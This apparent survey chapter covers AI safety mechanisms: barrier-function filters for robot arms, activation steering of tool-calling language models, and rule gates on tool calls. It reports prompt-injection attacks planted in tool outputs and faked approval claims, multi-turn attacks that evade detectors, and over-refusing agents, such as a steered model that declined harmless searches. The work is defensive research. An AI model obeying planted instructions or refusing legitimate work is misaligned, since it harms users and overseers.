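### One arm and one wall

Suppose an arm has 0.2 m of clearance beyond its margin, α is 1 per second, and the policy commands a speed of 0.5 m/s towards the wall. Moving at speed u reduces b at rate u, so the condition becomes −u ≥ −0.2, or u ≤ 0.2, and the filter slows the arm to 0.2 m/s. The permitted speed shrinks with the clearance, so after one second the arm has 0.074 m left and moves at 0.074 m/s, and it never reaches the margin.

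If the camera overstates the clearance by 0.3 m, the filter computes b = 0.5 and allows the full 0.5 m/s. The arm crosses the true margin after about half a second and can end up as much as 0.3 m inside it, unless it hits the wall first. The computed b stays positive and the computed condition holds throughout, so the error would not appear in a log of the filter's calculations.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) restores the guarantee by tightening the condition to allow for a known limit on the error. If the error here never exceeds 0.3 m, the rule becomes u ≤ α(b − 0.3), which brings the speed back to 0.2 m/s. But when the camera is accurate, the arm stops 0.3 m short of the margin, perhaps out of reach of its target. In other systems, the stricter condition may leave no permitted action.

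The limit on the error must also hold for every image, whereas machine-learning researchers usually measure average error. Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, and estimated its tilt from camera images. The standard filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the stricter one kept it inside. Even in the successful run, the largest error was 0.201, above the assumed limit of 0.2.

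### AEGIS

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to π0.5, one of the robot policies that follow written instructions, without retraining it. AEGIS sets up its barrier in four steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way. (A later filter, *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), uses the policy's own attention instead.)
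2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software discards outlying points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest.
4. The barrier b measures the gap between this ellipsoid and another one around the gripper.

The quadratic program then takes about 0.4 milliseconds per action.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they built by adding obstacles to 16 household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. The obstacle is near the target object in half the scenarios and blocks the arm's path in the other half. The benchmark has 1,600 episodes, and a collision doesn't end an episode.

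When the gripper could move but not rotate, AEGIS raised the collision avoidance rate (the share of episodes without a collision) from 18.7% to 77.9%, and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. With rotation allowed, the avoidance rate rose from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) later ran the published code with a different vision-language model and got a similar avoidance rate of 69.3%.

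The proof covers only the gripper and the one named obstacle, and it assumes that each ellipsoid completely encloses its object. Step 3 can break that assumption because it removes the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud, which could include a real part of the obstacle, such as the neck of a bottle. Hu and colleagues name such over-filtering as one cause of the remaining collisions, along with choosing the wrong obstacle, misjudging the obstacle's position, and hitting the obstacle with an unguarded part of the arm.

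They also plot b as the robot approaches an obstacle and treat b staying positive as confirmation that the filter works. The plot does show that the program is enforcing its condition. But if b is computed from the perceived obstacle, it would also stay positive in the misjudged-wall example.

### VLPSA

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. It divides the workspace into small cells, uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is a smooth function that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive between them, so it can serve as a single barrier for the whole scene, whatever the obstacles' shapes.

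The filter enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the robot's surface. To protect the gaps between those points, it thickens every obstacle by the spacing of the points. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026) proved in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* that if all the points stay clear of the thickened obstacles, the whole surface stays clear of the real ones. VLPSA adds points around a held object and extends the proof to that object.

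This proof covers far more than the one for AEGIS, but it assumes that the map includes every obstacle at its full size or larger, that the held object does not shift in the gripper, and that the motors closely follow the commanded speeds.

The experimenters reran the unfiltered policy and AEGIS on SafeLIBERO under the same conditions as VLPSA. They gave AEGIS the obstacle's identity, ran all controllers at 100 steps per second, slightly changed the success criteria, and excluded collisions that the simulator registered between objects that were visibly apart. The AEGIS results therefore differ somewhat from the original ones.

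| System | No collision | Task success | Success without a collision | Failure without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% | 38.7% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% | 39.1% |

*Share of 1,600 episodes, from Wilkinson and colleagues' VLPSA study. The last column is the first minus the third.*

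VLPSA had a collision in 8.8% of episodes, about a third of the rate for AEGIS. Wilkinson and colleagues write that a filter covering the full body and the complete environment should in principle prevent all collisions. They attribute VLPSA's collisions to obstacles that the sensors never observed, held objects that slipped, and a simulation fault. The simulator's invisible collision shapes can be larger than the visible objects, and bumping into one can throw the arm off its commanded motion and into a real collision.

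The researchers also ran VLPSA on a real arm that put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The arm completed the task twice in one continuous trial, and the computed barrier value stayed positive. They did not report a collision rate for the real arm.

### How much is due to perception?

Agarwal's experiments come closest to separating perception error from the other causes. Agarwal's filter extends AEGIS by tracking moving obstacles and by guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, using five ellipsoids in all. In one set of 624 episodes, the obstacle moved 300 mm and then stopped. Agarwal replaced the filter's estimates, one at a time, with the true values from the simulator.

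| Information available to the filter | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Estimated shape, motion tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Estimated shape, true motion | 20.2% |
| True shape and true motion | 18.4% |

*Results from Agarwal.*

Perfect perception removed only 4 of the 22.4 percentage points, so most of the remaining collisions must have had other causes. Perception errors can still be serious. In six episodes, the vision-language model named the wrong object, so the filter guarded that object instead of the real hazard.

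Averaged over six patterns of obstacle motion, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%. Part of the remainder comes from the definition of a collision, which counts any episode where the obstacle moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been, even if the arm never touched it. The arm touched the obstacle in only 13.2% of episodes. In the other collisions, it may have pushed something else into the obstacle.

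In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) also gave their filter the obstacles' true positions from the simulator, but collisions still occurred in 17.2% of SafeLIBERO episodes.

### Parts of the robot that the filter leaves out

Agarwal's filter, given exact information about the obstacle, had collisions in 21.9% of episodes when it guarded only the gripper and in 14.4% when it also guarded the wrist and forearm. Neither version guarded the elbow or upper arm. Even a filter that guards every part of the robot can still let an object the robot is carrying hit something. Leaving out the held object lowered VLPSA's collision avoidance from 91.2% to 76.7%, barely better than AEGIS.

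A simplified shape can cause the same problem as a missing part. English and colleagues model the gripper as an ellipsoid and the obstacles as spheres. To save computing time, they measure the gap from a point on the ellipsoid that is usually not the closest to the obstacle. While the shapes are apart, this shortcut can overstate the gap but never understate it, so any error is unsafe. On one task, their method avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS, and they suggest that the simplified geometry underestimated the clearance the gripper needed.

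### Time steps and motor limits

The basic proof assumes that the filter updates its command continuously, but real filters hold each command for a fixed interval. In the wall example, with α at 10 per second, as in AEGIS, and a clearance of 0.05 m, the filter allows 0.5 m/s. At that speed, if the filter updates 20 times a second, the arm covers 0.025 m before the next update, half of its clearance. If it updates 5 times a second, the arm covers 0.1 m and ends up 0.05 m inside the margin.

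Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that meeting the condition only at the update times does not guarantee safety. One of their remedies is the stricter condition

ḃ ≥ −αb + ½Tη,

where T is the update interval, αT is at most 1, and η is a limit on how quickly ḃ can fall. With T = 0.05 seconds, α = 10 and η = 2 m/s², the arm must stop approaching the wall 5 mm before the margin.

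Agarwal's filter has no such allowance, and it also ignores the obstacle's speed when calculating how fast the arm may move. With α = 10, if an obstacle approaches a stationary arm at 50 mm/s, the speed in Agarwal's tests, the filter makes the arm retreat at that speed only once the obstacle is 5 mm inside the margin.

Slow tracking updates seem to have mattered less. Collision rates stayed between 22.8% and 24.8% whether the filter updated the obstacle's position at every step or only every 20 steps (about once a second). Even with an update at every step, the estimated position was off by almost 50 mm on average.

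Motors also need time to change speed, which the simple wall example ignores. If the arm can slow by at most 1 m/s each second, stopping from 0.5 m/s takes 0.125 m. With α = 10, the filter starts to slow the arm only when 0.05 m of clearance is left, so the arm stops 0.075 m inside the margin. One solution is to subtract the stopping distance from b. Ames and colleagues describe a general version, in which b is the smallest clearance the robot would reach if it started a fixed evasive manoeuvre now, such as braking hard.

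Even a good evasive manoeuvre can be inadequate when the obstacle is moving. Wilkinson and colleagues note in the VLPSA study that avoiding a fast obstacle may require the arm to move faster than it can, and that the map lags further behind when the obstacle moves faster.

### When no action meets the condition

Sometimes the quadratic program has no solution. If an arm can stop instantly and the obstacles are stationary, standing still meets the condition as long as every b is at least zero. But a sudden correction to the map can put the arm inside two margins at once, where one requires it to move left and the other requires it to move right. Motor limits can cause conflicts too. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that can certify in advance that a solution will exist, but only for systems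 with linear equations of motion.

Engineers also have to decide what the robot should do when the filter has no solution. Agarwal's software carries out the policy's original action and records the event, so the arm is unprotected when it may already be too close to something. Stopping would usually be safer near a stationary obstacle, though not in front of a moving one. Agarwal doesn't report how often the filter had no solution, so it is unclear how many of the remaining collisions resulted from it.

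### Effects on task success

Filtering often helped the robot finish its task. Without a filter, π0.5 sometimes knocked over an obstacle, which then hid or blocked the object the robot was supposed to pick up.

VLPSA and AEGIS completed the task without a collision about equally often, in 52.1% and 54.4% of episodes respectively. VLPSA had far fewer collisions, but it also failed more often without hitting anything, in 39.1% of episodes compared with 18.6% for AEGIS. Avoiding those collisions is worth the extra failures if the obstacle is a person's hand, but probably not if it is a milk carton.

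Some of these failures happen because the filter changes the action but not the plan. If an obstacle is directly between the arm and its target, the permitted action closest to "move forward" is to move forward more slowly, so the arm can stop in front of the obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues also saw the policy repeatedly try to pick up an object that VLPSA blocked it from touching. On the tasks that vary the target object, VLPSA lowered overall success from 49.5% to 39.0% but raised success without a collision from 20.8% to 38.2%.

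The filter can also push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues found that the policy could behave erratically after AEGIS raised the arm unusually high. On the longest tasks, with rotation allowed, AEGIS reduced task success from 54.3% to 46.3%.

English and colleagues try to avoid these problems by correcting the plan while the policy is still generating it. π0.5 produces ten actions at a time, starting from random noise and refining it in ten rounds. After each round, their method predicts the gripper's path, makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition along the whole path, and passes the result to the next round. The policy can then adapt the rest of its plan to the correction.

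This method succeeded on 81.6% of tasks and avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes. English and colleagues compare these results with 68.1% and 77.9% for AEGIS. The AEGIS figures match those in the original AEGIS paper, where the system had to find the obstacles with cameras, so part of the improvement may come from access to the obstacles' exact positions. The largest gain was on the longest tasks, where success was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS.

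On a real arm, Agarwal's filter also made the robot safer, but the robot completed the task less often. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and it completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

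## Steering vectors in language models that call tools

A steering vector acts while the network is still computing, whereas the robot-arm filters adjusted a command after the network had produced it. In language models that call tools, steering can sometimes switch tool use on or off almost completely, and it has made some agents less likely to carry out harmful requests. But those agents either still committed many violations or also refused legitimate work.

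### Building a vector from contrasting examples

Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, write the mean difference behind a steering vector as

d = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻),

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations at one layer on examples with and without the behaviour.

Suppose a layer of the payments assistant had only three activations. Engineers record them on two invoices where the assistant asks the user before paying and on two where it pays without asking.

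| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first, invoice A | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Asks first, invoice B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| *Average* | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Pays at once, invoice C | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Pays at once, invoice D | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| *Average* | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Difference, d** | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The second number varies between invoices but has the same average in both groups, so its entry in d is 0. At a strength α of 0.5, steering adds αd to an activation h, changing it from (1, 6, 2) to (2, 6, 1.5).

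A mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the groups, intended or not. If invoices A and B were both in a foreign currency, the vector would partly represent foreign currencies. Closely matched examples reduce this problem. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same function.

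### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers usually choose the layer for a steering vector by trying different layers. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) describes adding the vector at each layer in turn and measuring how much tool use falls. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier at every layer and chose the layer whose activations best predicted an unsafe call.

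Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that the layer that best predicts a behaviour is not always the best layer for changing it. Mittal and colleagues found this in the small model Phi-3.5-mini, where steering improved compliance at layer 16 but not at layer 27, where a classifier worked best.

Researchers most often choose the strength α by trying a fixed set of values and keeping the one whose outputs score highest. According to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), those who steer several layers normally use one value for all of them, because a separate search for each layer takes too much computation. To protect legitimate work, Bonás and colleagues also rejected any strength that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks by more than five percentage points. Among the remaining strengths, they chose the weakest that performed about as well as the best.

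Methods also differ in which tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) they steer. Gong and colleagues changed the activation only at the last token of the prompt. Mittal and colleagues added their vector at every step of the response. Bonás and colleagues added theirs both while the model read the prompt and at every step of the response.

### Steering only when a detector fires

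A vector that makes the payments assistant more cautious would also slow routine payments. Conditional steering tries to avoid this by steering the model only when a detector fires. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) describes a 2025 method that builds a second vector, called a condition vector, from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If a new activation matches the condition vector closely enough, the software adds the steering vector.

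The detector and the steering vector both have to work. If the detector catches 90% of dangerous inputs and the vector prevents 80% of the violations on those inputs, 28% of the violations still happen (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an activation-based detector on six models. It measures how far the activation has moved in a dangerous direction since the conversation began, so several small shifts can together trigger an alarm. On the MT-AgentRisk benchmark, where an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, the detector caught every attack and raised false alarms on 12% of harmless conversations. On the other benchmark, ASEval, where harmful instructions appear among many ordinary steps, it caught 60% to 85% of attacks, depending on the model, with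 no false alarms.

These detectors may respond to something other than harm. In a test on one model, a similar detector flagged all malicious instructions inserted into the agent's input, but also 98% of harmless instructions inserted in the same format. Detection was much weaker when the agent itself decided to take the unsafe action. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection scored only 0.65 to 0.71 on the more capable models. Enforcing a spending limit requires detecting the agent's own unsafe decisions, because the payments assistant can exceed 500 dollars without an attacker.

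### Switching tool calls on and off

Gong and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open model that starts every tool call with a special marker, so they could tell from the first token of a response whether the model was calling a tool. They averaged the difference in activations at layer 24 over 300 pairs of coding requests, then added or subtracted the resulting vector in other situations.

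| Situation | Calls stopped by subtracting the vector | Calls started by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 new pairs of coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| 300 pairs about web search, databases and email | 100% | 100% |
| 160 requests that imply a need for a tool without asking for an action | 93.1% | not reported |
| 200 decisions of each kind in telecom customer service | 36.7% | 70.0% |

*Results for Qwen3-8B, from Gong and colleagues. For the second row, they rescaled the vector to suit each domain.*

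The coding results look perfect partly because the experimenters kept only pairs in which changing the verb changed the decision. The customer-service conversations, from the τ²-Bench benchmark, were much more like real agent work, with 5,000 to 16,000 tokens, 16 to 43 tools and earlier calls in the context. Most calls there still went ahead despite steering, although the vector's direction clearly mattered, since a random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

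Subtracting the vector lowered the model's raw score for the tool-call marker by 7.48 on average in the coding pairs and by 5.55 in customer service. A call stops only if this drop is larger than the marker's lead over the next most likely token. The smaller drop in customer service probably explains part of its lower success rate, and larger leads may explain the rest.

A 36.7% success rate is far too low to enforce a ban on calls. If attempts were independent, steering would stop all of an agent's first three attempts only about 5% of the time (0.367³).

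The vector is also too general to enforce most limits. A 100-dollar transfer and a 900-dollar transfer start with the same marker, so suppressing calls blocks both. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that increasing the steering strength moved five models from almost never calling a tool to almost always calling one, and that they still mostly chose appropriate tools. This is useful for an agent that calls tools too often or too rarely. But *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* found that suppressing calls noticeably hurt performance in two of three domains, and that inducing extra calls usually hurt it too.

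### From single prompts to working agents

Researchers often tune a steering vector on single prompts and then use it in an agent that acts over many steps. Comparing the two settings at only one strength can be misleading. Suppose a vector prevents 20% of violations in chat at strength 1 and 80% at strength 2, but in an agent it prevents none at strength 1, 20% at strength 2 and 80% at strength 3. At strength 2, the vector seems to lose three quarters of its effect in the agent, but raising the strength to 3 restores it. If the agent's prevention rate instead levelled off at 20%, a higher strength would not help. An engineer has to measure several strengths in both settings to distinguish these cases.

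Bonás and colleagues tested whether vectors built from single responses to harmful requests also work in other languages, larger models and agents that carry out their calls. The requests involved discrimination, invasion of privacy, deception and manipulation. A response counted as unsafe if it proposed a valid tool call that advanced the request, even if the model also refused in words.

Their vector generalises the mean difference. For each request, they sampled four responses and calculated the share that were unsafe. They weighted the request's activation by that share minus the average across requests. If the average is 0.25, a request with two unsafe responses out of four has a weight of +0.25, and one with none has a weight of −0.25. They subtracted the resulting vector to reduce unsafe calls.

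Well-behaved models produce few unsafe responses to learn a steering vector from, so the researchers also tried labels from a compressed copy of each model. For two of the three small models, the compressed copy misbehaved more often than the original. Vectors learned from the original models' labels and from the compressed copies' labels had similar effects.

In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors built from one language reduced the share of unsafe responses by an average of 44 percentage points in that language and 20 points in the four others. Transfer between languages was uneven. The Hindi vector reduced unsafe responses to Hindi prompts by 40 points, but vectors from other languages reduced them by only 5.

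The experimenters also translated vectors from small models to larger ones, using a linear map fitted on harmless inputs. This lowered the unsafe share by 35 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 8 points in Ministral-3-14B. It had no use in Qwen3.5-27B because the Qwen models made no relevant calls in the development tests, so there was nothing to suppress. None of the study's interventions lowered accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks by more than 3 points.

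The sizes of these reductions are uncertain because language models judged which calls were unsafe. In an audit of the results for Llama-3.1-70B, two judges, Claude and Grok, disagreed on 59% of 952 possible violations. The estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

The test closest to real use had 400 tasks in 16 simulated environments where the agent's calls took effect. With the same vector and strength as before, steering still reduced the number of unsafe trajectories in Llama-3.1-8B, from 238 (59.5%) to 166 (41.5%). It did not significantly reduce the number in Ministral-3-8B.

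### Steering towards refusal

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, steered web-browsing agents because training them to browse the web had made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks. The steering vectors came entirely from chat data. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish 920 harmful instructions from 920 harmless ones, then used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors at five layers.

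| Agent | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% → 96% | 0% → 98% | 73% → 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 4% → 94% | 0% → 55% | 69% → 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% → 45% | 0% → 0% | 76% → 63% |

*Before and after steering, from Hahm and colleagues.*

The steering vector made the Llama agent refuse requests in general, and at one point it declined to search for bananas. The Qwen agent kept most of its usefulness but still completed 27% of the harmful tasks, compared with 57% before steering.

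None of the strengths tested on Llama gave a good compromise between refusing harmful tasks and accepting harmless ones. At strength 15, the agent refused 16% of harmful tasks and no harmless ones. At strength 20, it refused nearly everything. Increasing the strength from 10 to 15 even raised the share of harmful tasks the agent completed, from 35% to 53%. An engineer who tuned the strength on a few examples could easily choose a value at which the agent refuses too few harmful tasks or too many harmless ones.

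Hahm and colleagues recommend a different method, which starts the agent's response with a sentence about refusing harmful requests. With this method, the Llama agent refused 79% of the harmful web tasks, and success on harmless tasks fell by at most 5 percentage points across the agents tested.

### Steering compared with a one-line reminder

Wang and colleagues also compared changing a model's activations with adding text to its input. They collected 111 runs in which three Qwen3 models had obeyed an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool's output. For each run, they returned to the moment before the harmful action, intervened and let the model continue. They counted an intervention as a success if the model dropped the attacker's action and still worked on the user's task.

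A one-line reminder succeeded in 52% of cases with Qwen3-14B, 47% with Qwen3-32B and 20% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The main alternative was a set of artificial tokens tuned to push the activations away from the dangerous direction. These tokens succeeded in at most 10% of cases when the direction was learned from other kinds of task. Tokens tuned for a random direction did at least as well on two of the models, so the learned direction probably contributed little.

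The experimenters tested ordinary steering only on 37 cases with Qwen3-14B. If u is the dangerous direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the usual value of h·u on clean inputs, the edit was

h ← h − α(h·u − μ)u.

With α = 1, this moves the activation back to its usual position along u. With α = 2, the activation ends up just as far from that position, on the opposite side.

| Layer and strength | Success rate |
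|---|---|
| Best layer, halfway through the network, α = 2 | 68% |
| Three middle layers together, α = 2 | 43% |
| Layers outside the middle, α = 2 | 5% |
| Any layer, α of 1 or less | At most 16% |
| No steering | 0% |

*Results for Qwen3-14B, from Wang and colleagues. The middle layers include the best one.*

Removing the dangerous signal was therefore not enough, and steering worked well only when it went past that point. Steering late in the network moved the activations furthest along u but almost never changed the action, probably because earlier layers had already determined it.

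At its best setting, steering beat the reminder's 52% by 16 points, but the evidence is weak. That result is the highest of many on the same 37 cases, although a smaller trial had found the same peak. The reminder's rate also seems to come from a different set of cases, since 19 successes out of 37 would round to 51% and 20 to 54%. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

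Wang and colleagues chose the reminder for their full system, partly because it leaves a visible record in the transcript. When the detector fires, the system adds this reminder, a warning that quotes the suspicious text. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. In some other tests, however, small models obeyed the planted instruction more often after the reminder.

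The detector caught every attack behind the 25% figure on MT-AgentRisk. The attacks that still succeeded did so because the models carried on despite the warning. In a smaller test that stopped the agent as soon as the detector fired, no MT-AgentRisk attack succeeded on any of the six models. A gate with hand-written rules for individual calls blocked none of these attacks, since each call was permissible on its own.

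### Following written rules

Mittal and colleagues studied whether models keep to an organisation's rules during ordinary work, rather than whether they refuse obviously harmful requests. They used 800 workplace scenarios, each involving some of 21 values such as privacy, integrity and innovation. The models described what they would do but called no tools. A response counted as compliant only if another language model judged that it upheld every relevant value.

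| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Steering only | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Values listed in the prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Both | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

*Share of 800 scenarios that were fully compliant, from Mittal and colleagues.*

Listing the values in the prompt helped Qwen and Mistral more than steering did. Adding steering to the prompt gained each model another 2 or 3 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Phi improved much more, and Mittal and colleagues could not explain why. Even the best combinations failed on about a quarter of scenarios, and they write that their method "shifts a distribution of behaviour rather than enforcing anything".

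They also found that vectors for different values can point in nearly the same direction. When they contrasted responses that upheld all of a scenario's values with responses that violated them all, the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means an identical direction. Each vector mostly represented compliance in general. Their improved method contrasts a prompt that lists every value with one that omits a single value, which produces much more distinct vectors.

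With another set of vectors, each built from scenarios about a single value, steering towards one value changed the others at least as much as the intended one. In Qwen and Mistral, compliance with the intended value fell on average. An engineer therefore can't assume that a vector for "respect the spending limit" would affect only spending.

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether cases complied with regulations and platform rules in 20 areas. They steered two Llama models towards or away from the verdict "compliant", at four strengths and on two groups of cases. None of the 16 results was significantly better than no steering. On the cases where the verdict seemed least sensitive to the rule, the larger model's accuracy was 92.1% without steering and at most 92.3% with it.

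There was little room for improvement on those cases, but the vector's design may also be at fault. It pushes the model towards the same verdict whether or not the case complies, so it can correct some errors only by risking others. It also contains no information about the particular rule. Deleting the rule from the prompt changed only about 6% of these models' verdicts, which suggests they could often guess the answer from the case alone. The standard prompt also cut off each rule after 300 characters, so the relevant part may sometimes have been missing.

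### Why a vector can work backwards

In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues showed that a steering vector can fail on some inputs or push the model in the opposite direction, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* gives an explanation that accounts for both outcomes: a fixed vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to and on the later layers.

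Let F(h) be the payments assistant's score for asking the user before it pays. For a small α, adding αd changes the score by about

α d · ∇F(h),

where ∇F(h) lists how much the score would rise if each activation increased slightly. In the example above, d is (2, 0, −1). On an invoice where ∇F(h) is (1, 0, 0), the score rises by 2α. On another invoice where it is (0, 0, 1), the score *falls* by α, so the vector makes the assistant less likely to ask.

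If invoices from one supplier consistently produce the second kind of activation, steering will fail on all of them, even if it works well on average.

### Limiting the side effects

Steering for one trait can weaken a model's other safeguards, and even a vector for a desirable trait may mostly change something else. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits in an agent, and all five mainly made it act more independently and defer less to its user. The vector for judging risk changed the measure of independence by 1.29 standard deviations but the measure of risk judgment by only 0.40. Adding such a vector to make the payments assistant more careful might make it ask fewer questions.

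Conditional steering limits these effects to the inputs that trigger the detector. Another approach is to adjust the strength as the model writes. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which uses steering to help agents complete tasks, adapts a 2024 method by Daniel Scalena and colleagues. Before each token, the software compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without steering. It then uses the largest strength α that satisfies

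D(P ‖ P_α) ≤ ε,

where P and P_α are the two sets of probabilities, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much they differ, and ε is a limit that the designer chooses.

This keeps the steered model close to its normal behaviour, which is a problem when that behaviour is a violation. Suppose the payments assistant is 99% likely to begin a forbidden transfer. Cutting that probability to 1% would require a divergence of about 4.5, but with ε = 0.5, steering can lower it only to about 57%.

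## Deterministic gates on tool calls

A gate can reject a forbidden tool call after the model has written it, so it doesn't need to make the call unlikely. This requires a correct translation of the written rule into code. *NOMOS* documents that translation for a simulated airline's rules, such as "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."

The airline is part of τ²-Bench, where a simulated customer asks the agent to book, change or cancel flights. The agent's prompt contains the airline's rules, but the tools often carry out calls that break them. Without a gate, an agent running on the open model gemma-4-26B broke a rule in 66.3% of its calls to tools that change the database.

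### From a sentence to a rule

The compiler in *NOMOS* works in four steps:

1. Software splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, picking a condition from a fixed list and the tools it should apply to. It does this five times.
3. Ordinary code checks each proposal and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. Proposals that win a majority vote across the five attempts go into a file, each with the sentence it came from.

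Engineers write the list of conditions and the code that evaluates each one by hand, so the gate never runs code written by the language model. For the basic-economy sentence, the model picked the condition "the cabin is basic economy" and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. When the agent calls that tool, the gate takes the reservation number from the call and looks up the cabin in its record of earlier tool results. If the cabin is basic economy, the gate blocks the call and returns an error that names the rule and its source sentence.

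This rule can miss violations because it forbids a call only while the record shows that the condition holds. If the agent never looked up the reservation, the gate has no cabin on record and allows the call. A precondition such as "the user has confirmed" instead blocks the call until the record contains the required fact. In a second test, with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the gate allowed only two violations, both of them database changes that the agent made without first looking up the reservation.

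### Checking the rule before it runs

The language model proposed 79 rules for the airline, and ten were kept. Most of the others were duplicates, but 29 had structural faults. One fault was requiring the customer's confirmation for eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. In the benchmark's retail domain, the sentence about authenticating customers became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool.

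The checks that catch these faults mostly compare names. For the basic-economy rule, they confirm that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists and takes the reservation number the condition needs, and that no other rule demands the opposite. In a test on a separate set of proposals with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

Comparing names can't show whether a rule preserves the meaning of the sentence it was compiled from. A second test therefore replays recorded conversations and counts how often each rule would have blocked a call in a conversation that ended successfully. In a telecom domain, the compiler had turned "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue. The replay showed that this rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests,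 which is above the test's 90% alarm threshold.

### The exception that the rule lost

The basic-economy rule passed all of these tests, but it is wrong. The airline lets customers upgrade a basic-economy booking to a better cabin as long as the flights stay the same. One tool changes both flights and cabins, so the gate also blocks permitted upgrades.

The replay did not raise an alarm because the rules together blocked only 72% of the calls to that tool, mostly for lack of a fresh confirmation. The experimenters found the error when they asked a language model to judge the gate's refusals in successful conversations. The basic-economy rule accounted for 15 of these refusals, and in all 15 the agent was trying to change only the cabin. At least four were mistakes. In the other 11, the judge objected to the call for reasons the gate doesn't check, such as how the agent had presented the price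 difference.

A comparison with a separate set of hand-written rules had not revealed the problem, because the people who wrote them had made the same mistake. Those rules also required all 228 refusals that the compiled airline rules produced on the recorded conversations. A correct rule would block the call only if the recorded cabin is basic economy and the requested flights differ from the recorded ones.

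### Why the model's own claims don't count

The gate updates its record only from tool results and the user's messages. If the model writes "the customer has confirmed", the record stays the same, because that statement may be wrong or may repeat a claim that an attacker planted in a document.

The experimenters tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. Their one-page set of rules for its banking tasks compiled into three gate rules. One allows payments only to recipients named by the user or listed in the account's payment history. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs without the gate and in none with it. In another 144 runs, the planted text also included claims that the account holder had approved the payment and that the recipient was known. The agent attempted the attacker's call in 61 of these runs, and the gate blocked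 it every time.

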